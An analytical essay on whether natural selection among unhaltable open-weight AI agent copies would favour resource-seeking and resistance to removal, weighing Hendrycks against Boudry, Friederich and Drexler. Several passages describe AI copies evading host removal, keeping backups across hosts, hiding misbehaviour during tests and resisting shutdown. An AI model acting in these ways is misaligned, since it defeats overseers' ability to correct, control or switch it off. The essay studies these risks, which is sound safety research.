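# Natural selection among open-weight AI agents that no one can switch off

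## What open-weight agents are and what natural selection requires

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Software that lets the model take actions turns it into an agent, and people can run such agents on any number of machines with no common owner. Some researchers expect natural selection to favour the copies that gather resources and resist removal. Others reply that people still decide which AI systems to copy, or that the copies would hardly evolve. Judging the dispute requires knowing what a copy is, which is a question for machine learning, and what selection needs, which is a question for evolutionary biology.

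### What a copy consists of

A language model is a very long list of numbers plus a fairly short program that combines them with incoming text to produce the next piece of text. Training sets the numbers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI put online for download in early November 2026, has about 2.8 trillion of them, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Only about 104 billion are active at a time. At four bits per number, a common compression, the list takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an external disk. Running the model is harder because the numbers have to be in fast memory, which requires a server full of data-centre chips.

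Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. It can change all of a model's weights, which produces a new file as large as the original, or it can leave them fixed and train a small add-on called an adapter. In the usual adapter method, a large matrix of weights W stays fixed while training adjusts two thin matrices, A and B, and the model then computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while A and B with a short side of 16 hold 131,072 in total, less than one per cent as many. A change in behaviour can therefore be shared as a small file that works with any copy of the same base model.

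Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro gives an idea of how much a model can change with further training. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is the July model, Kimi K3, with much more training. Moonshot also removed hacking-related data from that training. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without removing the data. No outside tester confirmed the figures, but they describe two closely related models that differ in one trait.

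A model only takes in text and puts out text. An agent also has a scaffold, which includes a program that sends the model a goal and a list of tools, reads the output, carries out any command in it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. Instructions, stored memory and access to accounts are part of the scaffold too. Someone can duplicate an agent by copying the weights and the scaffold, which together amount to a folder of files.

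### Why nobody can recall published weights

A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and users reach it through an interface. The developer can watch for misuse, ban an account, repair a weak safeguard or retire the model. Releasing the weights permanently ends this control, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anyone can then strip out the safeguards, pass copies on and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is stored in the weights, so people who hold the weights can often undo it easily. Deleting the original download page does not remove existing copies. Licences do little to prevent misuse. K3.1 Pro's licence lets people modify and redistribute the model and puts its conditions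 on large businesses, and a company can enforce a licence only against someone it can find and sue.

However, losing control over weight files differs from losing control over running agents, because a file does nothing until it is run. An unhalted copy is a running copy that no single authority can switch off. Releasing weights does not by itself produce an unhalted copy, since a hosting company can still stop a copy on a server it rents out. Release does remove the only switch that would have stopped all copies at once.

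### How good the open models are at the end of 2026

Researchers usually measure the lag between open and closed models in months, by comparing an open model's release date with that of the first closed model to score about as well. In May 2026, *Open-weight models*, a running series by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the group's index of overall capability. Epoch AI noted that this is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in hacking skill. In October, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

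In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks, but in a simulated attack on a company network it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, judged the same model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted a curve to the length of task that models can finish and found a lag of about 4.4 months.

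Four to seven months is thus a fair summary of the lag, but it can hide a large difference in what models can do when the closed ones have just jumped ahead. The joint test reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) took place at such a time. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, but in 41 attempts to build a working attack on the software inside the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten tries, on a network with no defenders.

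The newest evidence is more limited. In Moonshot's own table, K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on a coding benchmark, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It did worse in blind votes by users, placing 29th in the ranking for 16–22 November, which IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduced. The highest Chinese model was the older Kimi K3, in 22nd place. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released new closed models that month, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

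For selection, the models people run matter more than the lag. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to Hugging Face data in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). So the most capable open models have few copies, which need expensive machines, and the models that could spread widely are much weaker. Smaller models do catch up over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

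### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. The members of a population differ, offspring inherit these differences at least in part, and some variants have higher fitness, meaning that they contribute more to the later population because they survive better or reproduce faster. When all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes. The conditions are not specific to genes or cells, which is why people apply them to software.

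A hypothetical example shows what each condition does. In a population of 100 copies of an agent, ten carry some variation. In every round, a plain copy leaves one successor and a variant leaves an average of 1.2. Variants make up 41% of the population after ten rounds and 81% after twenty. If successors resemble their parents no more than they resemble other agents, the variants' share stays near 10%. If both kinds leave the same number of successors, the share changes only by chance. If all copies are identical, there is no variation to select. One objection to the idea of natural selection among agents is that computers copy files too exactly to produce variation.

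Several parts of an agent could carry heritable variation, meaning differences that pass to descendants.

| Part | What it holds | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | General abilities and habits | Full fine-tuning, or merging two models |
| Adapter | A narrow change in behaviour | A short training run, or swapping one file |
| Instructions | The goal and standing rules, in plain text | An edit, by a person or by the agent |
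| Memory | Notes, contacts, records of past jobs | Every task the agent performs |
| Tools | Access to a browser, a bank account, other programs | Gaining or losing a password or permission |
| Code | The loop that runs the model and restarts it | An edit, by a person or by the agent |

An agent's instructions and memory are the easiest parts to change, and a successor can receive whatever its parent recorded the day before, whereas animals pass on very little of what they learn through their genes. Tools are an awkward case because two copies with the same password share one account, and both lose access if someone closes it.

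### Selection by persistence

Some philosophers of biology think Lewontin's list is too strict. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) argue in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* that selection can occur in a population whose members never reproduce. Their argument builds on earlier work, including a 2008 paper by Frédéric Bouchard. They replace heredity with "memory", which requires the mix of variants in the population to stay fairly stable over time, by whatever means, and they define fitness as a variant's capacity to raise the proportion of things like itself.

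The simplest case is pure persistence. Suppose 1,000 agents run and none ever makes a copy. Half belong to a variant that loses 1% of its members a day, and half to one that loses 2%. After a hundred days, about 183 of the first variant and 66 of the second remain, so the first variant's share has risen from 50% to 73%. After a year, roughly 13 of the first remain and probably none of the second. Persistence alone can only change the proportions of existing variants, and the population shrinks as it does so. Papale and colleagues accept this limit, and they too require something that refills the population to explain the origin of a new trait, as opposed to the spread of an old one.

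Their own simulation involves more than persistence. It has two types of unit on a grid of small environments, and at intervals the program wipes out every unit. Only the changes each type made to its surroundings remain, and these cause the surroundings to produce more of the same type. The type that shapes its surroundings better spreads, and strong shaping can beat a rival that lasts longer. The model includes no mutation, so it doesn't show whether improvements would accumulate. AI agents could spread in a similar way. An agent that publishes its own set-up files before its host shuts it down may cause strangers to start similar agents, even though it copied nothing itself.

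Many biologists would not count the survival of longer-lasting things as natural selection if nothing else is involved. For AI copies, this distinction matters a good deal if the worry is that they will keep getting better at surviving, because that requires new variants as well as survivors. It matters little if the worry is only which copies will still be around next year.

### Selection by people and selection by surroundings

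At present, people do nearly all the selecting among models, and a model spreads on Hugging Face because users find it useful, cheap or fashionable. The site held 2.96 million public model repositories at the end of July 2026, and 1.5% of them received 99.2% of the downloads, as 华尔街见闻 reported from the site's data. There is also plenty of variation. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on top of Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), which describes Hugging Face's autumn report.

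In the breeder scenario, named after the breeding of dogs and wheat, evolution is driven by people deciding which variants to copy. In the ecosystem scenario, the environment determines which variants multiply, though human actions can be part of that environment. A farmer who sprays a field kills insects on purpose, yet the field fills with resistant insects that the farmer never wanted. Hosting companies that hunt down troublesome agents could favor resistant agents in the same way. Copies that reproduce under human control are called domesticated, and those that reproduce outside it are called feral.

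### One imagined agent

Suppose a freelance translator named Ana builds an agent called Pilcrow that corrects the product descriptions of online shops. She downloads Qwen3.8-27B, a real model that Alibaba released in August 2026. Its 27 billion parameters take up about 13.5 gigabytes at four bits each. She trains an adapter on her own corrections, writes a page of instructions, and gives the agent a memory file, an email address and a payment account.

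Business is good, so Ana starts five copies of the agent on rented servers. These five and all their descendants form a lineage. Selection can't act on them yet because they are all alike. Then Ana trains a second adapter on the jobs that customers praised and attaches it to two of the copies. She changes a third copy's instructions so that it writes to shops and offers its services unasked. Each server costs twenty dollars a day. The copy that advertises brings in thirty dollars a day, and the two unchanged copies bring in fifteen each. Ana shuts down the unchanged copies and duplicates the advertiser. Because she chooses which copies to keep and duplicate, this is the breeder scenario, and the copies are domesticated.

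Now Ana loses interest and stops checking on the copies. The payment account keeps paying the server bills out of what each copy earns. A copy that earns less than twenty dollars a day eventually runs out of money, and the host's billing system cuts it off. Selection now happens without anyone comparing the variants or choosing between them, because only the copies that can pay their bills keep running.

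One further change makes Pilcrow feral. Suppose it has permission to rent servers, and its instructions tell it to add capacity when work piles up. A copy rents a machine, transfers its folder and starts the program there. As long as every copy depends on Ana's payment account, the payment company can end the whole lineage in an afternoon. If successors open their own accounts with different hosts, each shutdown removes only some of them. A copy is unhalted in the full sense if its files are stored with several hosts and it restarts on one when another shuts it down.

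A variant can gain a selection advantage just by avoiding removal for longer. Suppose a feral copy starts a new one every 50 days on average and hosts remove it after 40. It leaves 40/50 = 0.8 successors, which is its reproduction number, R, so its lineage shrinks. A variant that draws fewer complaints, because it sends less unsolicited mail, lasts 60 days and leaves 1.2 successors, so its lineage grows. Its selection advantage, s, is the difference between the two growth rates. Both variants gain copies at 1/50 a day, so s is the difference between their removal rates, 1/40 − 1/60, or about 0.8% a day.

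## The argument that selection favours copies that take resources and resist removal

Pilcrow's quieter variant spread without anyone deciding it should, because hosts took longer to remove it and so it left more successors. Some researchers expect similar selection in any lasting population of free-running agents, until most of the remaining copies are good at getting resources and hard to remove. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, made this case in 2023, and the European scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made a related one in April 2026. Neither publication is mainly about open-weight agents, but their shared reasoning fits such agents well.

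### Five premises and a conclusion

1. Copies of an agent differ from one another.
2. Successors inherit many of these differences.
3. Copies need computing power and money, and they compete for both.
4. Removal ends a copy, for instance when a host deletes it or a payment company closes its account.
5. Some inherited differences change how much a copy obtains or how soon someone removes it.
6. Therefore, differences that bring in more resources or delay removal become more common, even if no copy has any such aim.

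The step to the conclusion is arithmetic. George Price published the general form in 1970, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, relies on it because it contains no reference to genes or biology:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

z is a copy's value for some trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and a bar marks a population average. Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one round to the next, and Δz is the average trait of a copy's successors minus the copy's own. The first term on the right is positive if copies with more of the trait leave more successors. The second is negative if successors tend to lose the trait.

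Suppose ten copies of Pilcrow are running and four of them keep a backup with a second host. Copies with a backup leave 1.5 successors on average and the others leave 0.75. The overall average is 1.05 and the covariance is 0.18, so the share of copies with a backup rises by 0.18/1.05, from 40% to 57%. If one in five successors of the backed-up copies fails to inherit the backup, the second term of the Price equation becomes −0.12 and the share rises only to 46%. If three in ten fail, the share stays at 40% because the lost backups cancel the effect of selection.

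The equation holds for any kind of population, so the conclusion follows from the premises. But the equation can't show whether the premises are true of real agents.

| Step | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies differ | Empirical | Nearly everyone runs the same files with the same instructions |
| 2. Successors inherit differences | Empirical | New copies start from the original download, without their parent's changes |
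| 3. Copies compete | Empirical | Spare computing power is plentiful, or people pay the bills regardless |
| 4. Removal ends a copy | Empirical | Strangers restart removed copies from stored files at almost no cost |
| 5. Differences affect income or removal | Empirical | Survival depends mostly on luck, such as which host a copy landed on |
| 6. The favourable differences spread | Conceptual | Nothing, if steps 1 to 5 hold |

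Premise 5 requires the difference between copies to cause the success. Hendrycks, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, includes this requirement in the exact version of his conditions. Suppose all the copies with a cheerful greeting happen to run on a host that never checks for abuse. They will multiply, but not because of the greeting, and their advantage will vanish once the host starts checking.

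Premise 3 matters less to the conclusion than it may seem to. Copies with backups would gain share even if computing power were unlimited, because they would multiply faster than the others. Scarcity makes the losing variants shrink in number as well as in share. It also means that the copies could compete with people. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reason that AI systems and humanity draw on common resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. That would require the population to keep growing until it reached that point, which none of the five premises guarantees. For example, a population of agents that supports itself by correcting product descriptions could stop growing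 once it met the demand for that work.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the population lasts long enough for selection to change it. If every variant has a reproduction number (R) below 1, the copies die out, although a variant with R above 1 may appear first. A thousand copies with R at 0.8 would have about 4,000 descendants before dying out. If one new copy in 10,000 carried a change that lifted R above 1, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one of the 4,000 carried such a change.

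### Selection through companies and armies

Hendrycks wrote about AI in general, and mostly about systems that did not yet exist. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour. By selfish he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent has a motive. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats them both. The fluke does not plan this, but it descends from flukes that reproduced more because they did it.

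Hendrycks defines selfishness very widely, counting an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 survey that restates the argument, extends the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs, where the concern is the loss of human control. When the word is used this widely, the claim that selection favours selfish AIs comes close to the claim that it favours whatever spreads. The alarming claim is the narrower one that selection would favour deception, the pursuit of power and resistance to shutdown.

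Hendrycks bases that claim on competition between organisations. Companies and armed forces adopt the most effective AIs because their rivals will otherwise beat them. An AI instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught, so the second will do better when breaking the law gives an advantage. Managers check an AI's work carefully at first, then less after months without a mistake, and eventually give it control of bank accounts and decisions about staff. Companies with weaker designs copy the stronger ones.

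Hendrycks argues that selection also favours AIs that are hard to remove. If one AI is simple to deactivate and another is so tightly built into daily operations that switching it off would be costly, the owner is more likely to switch off the first, so the second is more likely to survive. He also expects testing to favour AIs that conceal misbehaviour. If a developer discards every AI that misbehaves in a test, those that behave well only during the test remain, much as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised when they were being tested.

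These are reasons why such traits could help an AI spread, but they do not show that the traits would outweigh others. In Hendrycks's own account of web browsers, Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer and some websites required it, but people still abandoned it for browsers that worked better. Being hard to remove did not keep it in use, at least in a market where users could install something else. Hendrycks also concedes in an appendix that selfishness in his sense need not involve self-preservation or the pursuit of power. An agent might spread better by giving resources to its offspring, or by sacrificing itself for its relatives.

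He thinks the conditions for natural selection are so easy to meet that only its intensity is in doubt. He expects it to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different kinds, and if economic or military competition is fierce. If one trustworthy company supplied every advanced AI, there would be little variation to select from, but he thinks this is very unlikely. As evidence that competition already weakens safety, he cites the history of the field. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that engineers could inspect, AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, and large language models acquired abilities that their makers discovered only after release. This history supports his claim that developers gave up transparency to gain performance, but it doesn't show that the later systems were harder to switch off.

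Hendrycks then asks whether the forces that make animals and people cooperate could also make AIs treat people well. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer in return. All-AI groups may do better than mixed groups. Hamilton's rule says that kin selection favours helping a relative when relatedness multiplied by the benefit exceeds the cost. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion that kin selection doesn't favour AIs helping people still holds, because people and AIs share no heritable information in the relevant sense. Two copies with identical files have a relatedness of 1, so the rule favours any help between them whose benefit exceeds its cost. Hendrycks also doesn't rely on AIs reasoning their way to morality, because that would require moral truths that reason can discover, that are good for people, and that AIs then act on.

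### What changes when copies run free

In Hendrycks's scenario, an AI's survival usually depends on what people and organisations choose to buy, install and keep, even if competition limits their choice. Because of that limit, he declines to separate artificial from natural selection. If a company selects a trait only because its rivals would win otherwise, he sees little point in calling the choice artificial, and on this reading nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do separate the two. So does the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who objects in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on who controls reproduction.

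This dispute matters much less for free-running copies, because no owner chooses which of them continue. A company will drop an AI that steals from it or blocks an update as soon as it notices, so a selfish trait can spread inside companies only if it goes unnoticed or earns more than it costs. A free-running copy has no owner to satisfy, so its success depends on paying for its servers and staying online, and being useful helps only if someone pays for it. Hosts, banks and victims can still remove it, but they have no reason to keep it.

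Free-running copies also lose the support of companies, which spend large sums on training better models and duplicate the good ones across thousands of machines. A free-running lineage has to pay for its own improvements or take them from other people's work. Hendrycks can count the whole AI industry as a source of variation and copying, but the argument about unhalted copies can count only what the copies and their surroundings provide.

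Hendrycks's remedies also depend on where selection happens. He proposes better training objectives, tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and an "artificial conscience", a separate module that checks an agent's possible actions and blocks the immoral ones. Anyone who holds an open-weight model can remove such a module or retrain the model on different objectives. Hendrycks also asks governments to regulate AI, advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, and urges companies and nations to cooperate to ease competition between them. Such cooperation could reduce the number of dangerous models that companies release, but it would not reduce competition among copies already running on their own.

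The remedy from Hendrycks that applies most easily to feral copies is an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's book. Cooperating AIs, with human help, would band together against any AI that tries to dominate or exploit others. Defenders could do this without the consent of whoever released the copies. Hendrycks warns that it would fail if one AI became stronger than all the rest combined, and that the cooperating AIs might collude against people.

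### Breeders, ecosystems and open weights

The terms "breeder scenario" and "ecosystem scenario" come from the paper Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Szathmáry co-wrote a well-known book on the major transitions in evolution, the rare events in which life acquired new forms of heredity and organisation. Their paper is about "evolvable AI", which the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

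They regard the breeder scenario as the less dangerous of the two, according to a detailed summary in The Brighter Side of News, *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Much of it already happens in research. In Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, researchers vary the instructions given to a language model, keep the versions that score best, and repeat. The Darwin Gödel Machine does something similar with the code of a software-writing agent. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to produce an altered version, and tests the result on coding benchmarks. The authors think the Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to an ecosystem because it also improves its own ability to make improvements, but people still choose the benchmarks.

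The argument's best evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes from artificial worlds. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray set no goal for them. Parasites appeared that lacked the copying steps and used those of their neighbours, the neighbours evolved resistance, and further parasites then exploited the first ones. Cooperative programs also arose, and cheats invaded them. Nobody designed the cheating, which supports the claim that no intention is necessary. However, Ray's programs could copy themselves from the start, and they ran in a world built for that purpose. Tierra therefore shows what can follow once replication, inheritance and competition are in place, but not that AI agents will reach that point.

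Open weights matter to the authors' argument because they weaken central control over copying. In passages Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they write that copying and modification are cheap in open-weight communities, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all shape what succeeds, so the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may train a model to be docile, but a platform may then keep the versions that hold users' attention, and attackers may keep those that are good at breaking into computers. Later selection can thus undo earlier selection. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, even if many people are doing it.

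The scenarios probably differ in degree. Ana's neglected copies, which still depended on her payment account, fell between them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want it turned into measurable thresholds, because without them regulators would have no reproducible way to tell when a deployed system had become evolvable enough to need controls. The authors themselves identify two thresholds that AI has not crossed. People still provide what AI systems need to maintain themselves, and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution. In April they wrote that no known agent was capable of full self-replication, though Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves.

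### Breeding for intelligence

Thousands of years of breeding made domestic animals easier to control. One argument against expecting the same of AI is that it is selected for a different kind of trait. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at opening gates, and breeding sweeter fruit doesn't interfere with the farmer's choice of seeds. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive the people overseeing it or get around restrictions. Selecting for this ability would then narrow the gap in ability that lets people stay in control.

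Animal breeders call the general effect a correlated response. If selection changes trait x by Δx, a second trait y changes by about b Δx, where b measures how far inherited differences in y go along with those in x. For milk and gate-opening, b is close to zero. If each extra point on a benchmark of general AI ability brought half a point of skill at getting around restrictions, five generations that each gained ten points would raise that skill by 25 points, although nobody selected for it. Developers can counter this by also selecting against the skill, or against any tendency to use it, as animal breeders did when they preferred calm animals. The argument therefore depends on how large b is and how well developers can measure y.

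Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro offers a little evidence about b. It was trained with hacking-related data filtered out, yet it kept most of the similar version's score on the company's test of hacking skill. Much of that skill therefore seems to come with general coding ability, or else the filtering missed a lot. One pair of models, tested by their own maker, isn't enough to tell which. The test also measures what a model can do when asked, not whether it would try to avoid shutdown unasked.

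Measuring y is also difficult because, as Müller and colleagues argue in their reply, breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, which limits their ability to find rare but catastrophic failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000 tasks. Ten thousand copies each doing a hundred tasks a day would produce it about ten times a day.

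### Simple parasites and borrowed code

None of this requires AI to be smarter than people. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. People also have desires that can be exploited. The authors mention the desire for sugar, for the active substance in cannabis, and for affection and attention, which chatbots can already provide. An agent that sends lonely users affectionate messages might receive money for its server without understanding why the messages work. The authors also cite cyanobacteria, which made much of the planet hostile to earlier life by releasing oxygen as a by-product of photosynthesis.

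The rabies example shows that a simple replicator can steer a more intelligent host, but not how likely software is to do so. The virus acts directly on the nervous system, and its lineage had a very long time to adapt to mammals. Language models have a different advantage, since training on human writing already enables them to produce text that people respond to.

AI agents might also acquire useful traits without relying on chance. Bacteria pick up resistance genes from other bacteria through horizontal gene transfer. Researchers have suggested that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find the code and add it, according to the news site Stuff. Programmers have published a great deal of code that such an agent could use. It could also pass its notes on to its successors and combine adapters trained by different people.

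This changes the second term in Price's equation. Suppose one in ten successors of the copies without a backup gains one because its parent found a way to survive outages and passed it on. If all the backed-up copies pass on their backups, the share with a backup rises from 40% to 61% in one round, compared with 57% from selection alone. If successors gained backups more often, the search for useful code would soon contribute more to the rise than selection does.

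This strengthens the prediction but makes the argument less attractive in one respect, because selection among copies with accidental differences doesn't require the agents to have any aim. An agent that searches for code to help it survive is already pursuing survival, if only because it can't finish its assigned work while switched off. If most of the improvement comes from such searches, the agents' instructions and training matter at least as much as selection, and a population of agents that never search for such code would change much more slowly.

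### Incomplete removal

The authors expect attempts to control evolving AI to breed resistance "unless 100% efficient", as pesticides and antibiotics do, so they want central human control over AI reproduction to be complete. This warning about containment applies most directly to copies that no one can switch off.

Suppose that 10,000 feral copies are running, of which 100 carry a change that makes them harder to find. Every forty days, hosts carry out a sweep that removes 99% of ordinary copies and 90% of the elusive ones. Between sweeps, the copies double every five days until there are 10,000 again. The first sweep leaves about 99 ordinary copies and 10 elusive ones. The elusive share rises from 1% at the start to 9% after one sweep, 50% after two and 91% after three. The number of survivors also rises, from 109 after the first sweep to about 550 after the third, even though the hosts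 put the same effort into each sweep.

The result depends on the time between sweeps. Elusive copies need almost seventeen days to multiply tenfold and make up for a sweep. If hosts swept every week, the expected number of survivors would fall below one after three sweeps, although no single sweep removed every copy. Selection would still favour the elusive variant, but the whole population would disappear unless a variant appeared that was much harder to find.

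## The argument that people remain the breeders of AI

Sweeps like these act on copies that already breed on their own. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), think AI does not yet do this, and that until it does, evolutionary theory gives little reason to expect selfish machines. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek, obedient animals.

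### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that populations can be more or less Darwinian. He compares them along several dimensions, such as how accurately offspring copy their parents, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Wild animals, which inherit nearly everything from their parents and vary a little, are close to the standard Darwinian case. Empires are marginal because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses are marginal too, because they multiply without varying.

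AI development is far from the standard case of natural selection. Companies take ideas from their rivals, so the lines of descent are tangled. A new model may be a complete redesign, and engineers have some idea of what their changes will do. According to Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people choose, with foresight, which designs continue. The imagined agent Pilcrow illustrates how this would change if an agent went feral.

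| | Wild animals | AI models in development | Feral copies of Pilcrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of differences | Copying errors, mixing of parents' genes | Engineers' designs | Edits to instructions and memory |
| Usual size of a change | Small | Anything up to a full redesign | One file at a time |
| Inheritance | From parents | From any published model or paper | From the parent's folder, plus borrowed files |
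| What decides who continues | Survival and mating | People's choices | Server bills and removal |

Feral copies would still vary and inherit traits differently from wild animals, which affects how quickly and smoothly a population adapts. But the kind of trait that spreads depends on what determines which copies continue, and in that respect feral copies would resemble wild animals.

### Control of reproduction

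Control of reproduction is also the usual test of domestication in animals. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that today's AI systems are fully domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself.

They accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. He starts from Lewontin's conditions, which cover both breeding and wild evolution, and then draws conclusions about selfishness that hold only when nobody guides the selection. Suppose three dogs in ten bite, biting is fully heritable, and the owner breeds only from the other seven. The covariance between biting and number of offspring is then −0.3, and biting disappears in one generation. If nobody controlled the breeding and biters got more food, the covariance could be positive. Price's equation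 applies in both cases, but the sign of the covariance depends on whether the breeder or the environment determines which dogs reproduce.

Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. Some owners have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich would count such weapons as domesticated as long as people controlled their reproduction. They claim only that selection by people doesn't lead to selfishness and dominance by default.

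One objection is that an intelligent AI might work out what its breeders want and hide its true aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with aims worth hiding is already selfish, so the objection assumes what it set out to explain. To count as Darwinian, the deception would also have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This answers the claim that selection turns AIs with no selfish aims into schemers, but it doesn't fully answer Hendrycks's point about testing, which requires only that some AIs behave worse outside tests than inside them, for whatever reason.

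### What training selects

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, reaches a similar view from how developers train models. In *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, 2026), he argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures, training procedures and data. Animals were selected as whole organisms by whether they lived long enough to reproduce, so every capacity they have served survival in some way. Training instead changes a model's parameters in whatever direction improves its performance on a task.

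The basic step of training is

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

θ is the full list of parameters, L measures the model's errors on the training tasks, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the errors grow fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Each step moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. Nothing dies at any step, and even a poor intermediate version contributes information to the next one. L usually contains no term for whether the system keeps running, so training gives a model no basic drive to survive, in Drexler's view. He expects such systems to respond when asked and otherwise to do nothing.

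Drexler allows for exceptions. Models learn from text written by people, who value their own survival and seek power, and the models can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for it. Self-preserving behaviour can also come from reinforcement learning, in which a model acts in an environment and receives rewards. If a training task takes 200 steps and gives a reward only at the end, a run interrupted at step 150 gets no reward, so training can favour avoiding interruption even when no agents are competing. He calls such risks contingent because they arise from particular design choices that developers and regulators can change.

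This describes well how a company makes a model, but it covers less of what happens afterwards. Once Ana stopped checking on Pilcrow, the billing system kept or ended whole running agents, which is the kind of selection Drexler says is missing from training. He also argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, since they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he has to show only that some safe designs exist. That may be fair for a company choosing what to build, but with open weights, one group's safe design does not prevent another group from building an unsafe one.

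### Competition between companies

Hendrycks expects competition to push companies towards deceptive AIs that are hard to control. Boudry and Friederich reply by pointing to two other dangerous technologies. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because passengers care about crashes. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competition would erode standards.

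Boudry and Friederich say these examples hold only where customers want safety and where regulation and liability law back them up. They add that AI, unlike aircraft and reactors, has so many uses that regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and that its makers don't fully understand how it works. Open weights add a difference that matters at least as much. An airline is a known company that can lose its licence and that a court can make pay, but a modified model on a private server may have no identifiable operator and no licence to revoke.

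Batu El and James Zou tested competition for approval more directly in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, let simulated audiences choose between them, and trained the models towards what the audiences preferred. In the headline results, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

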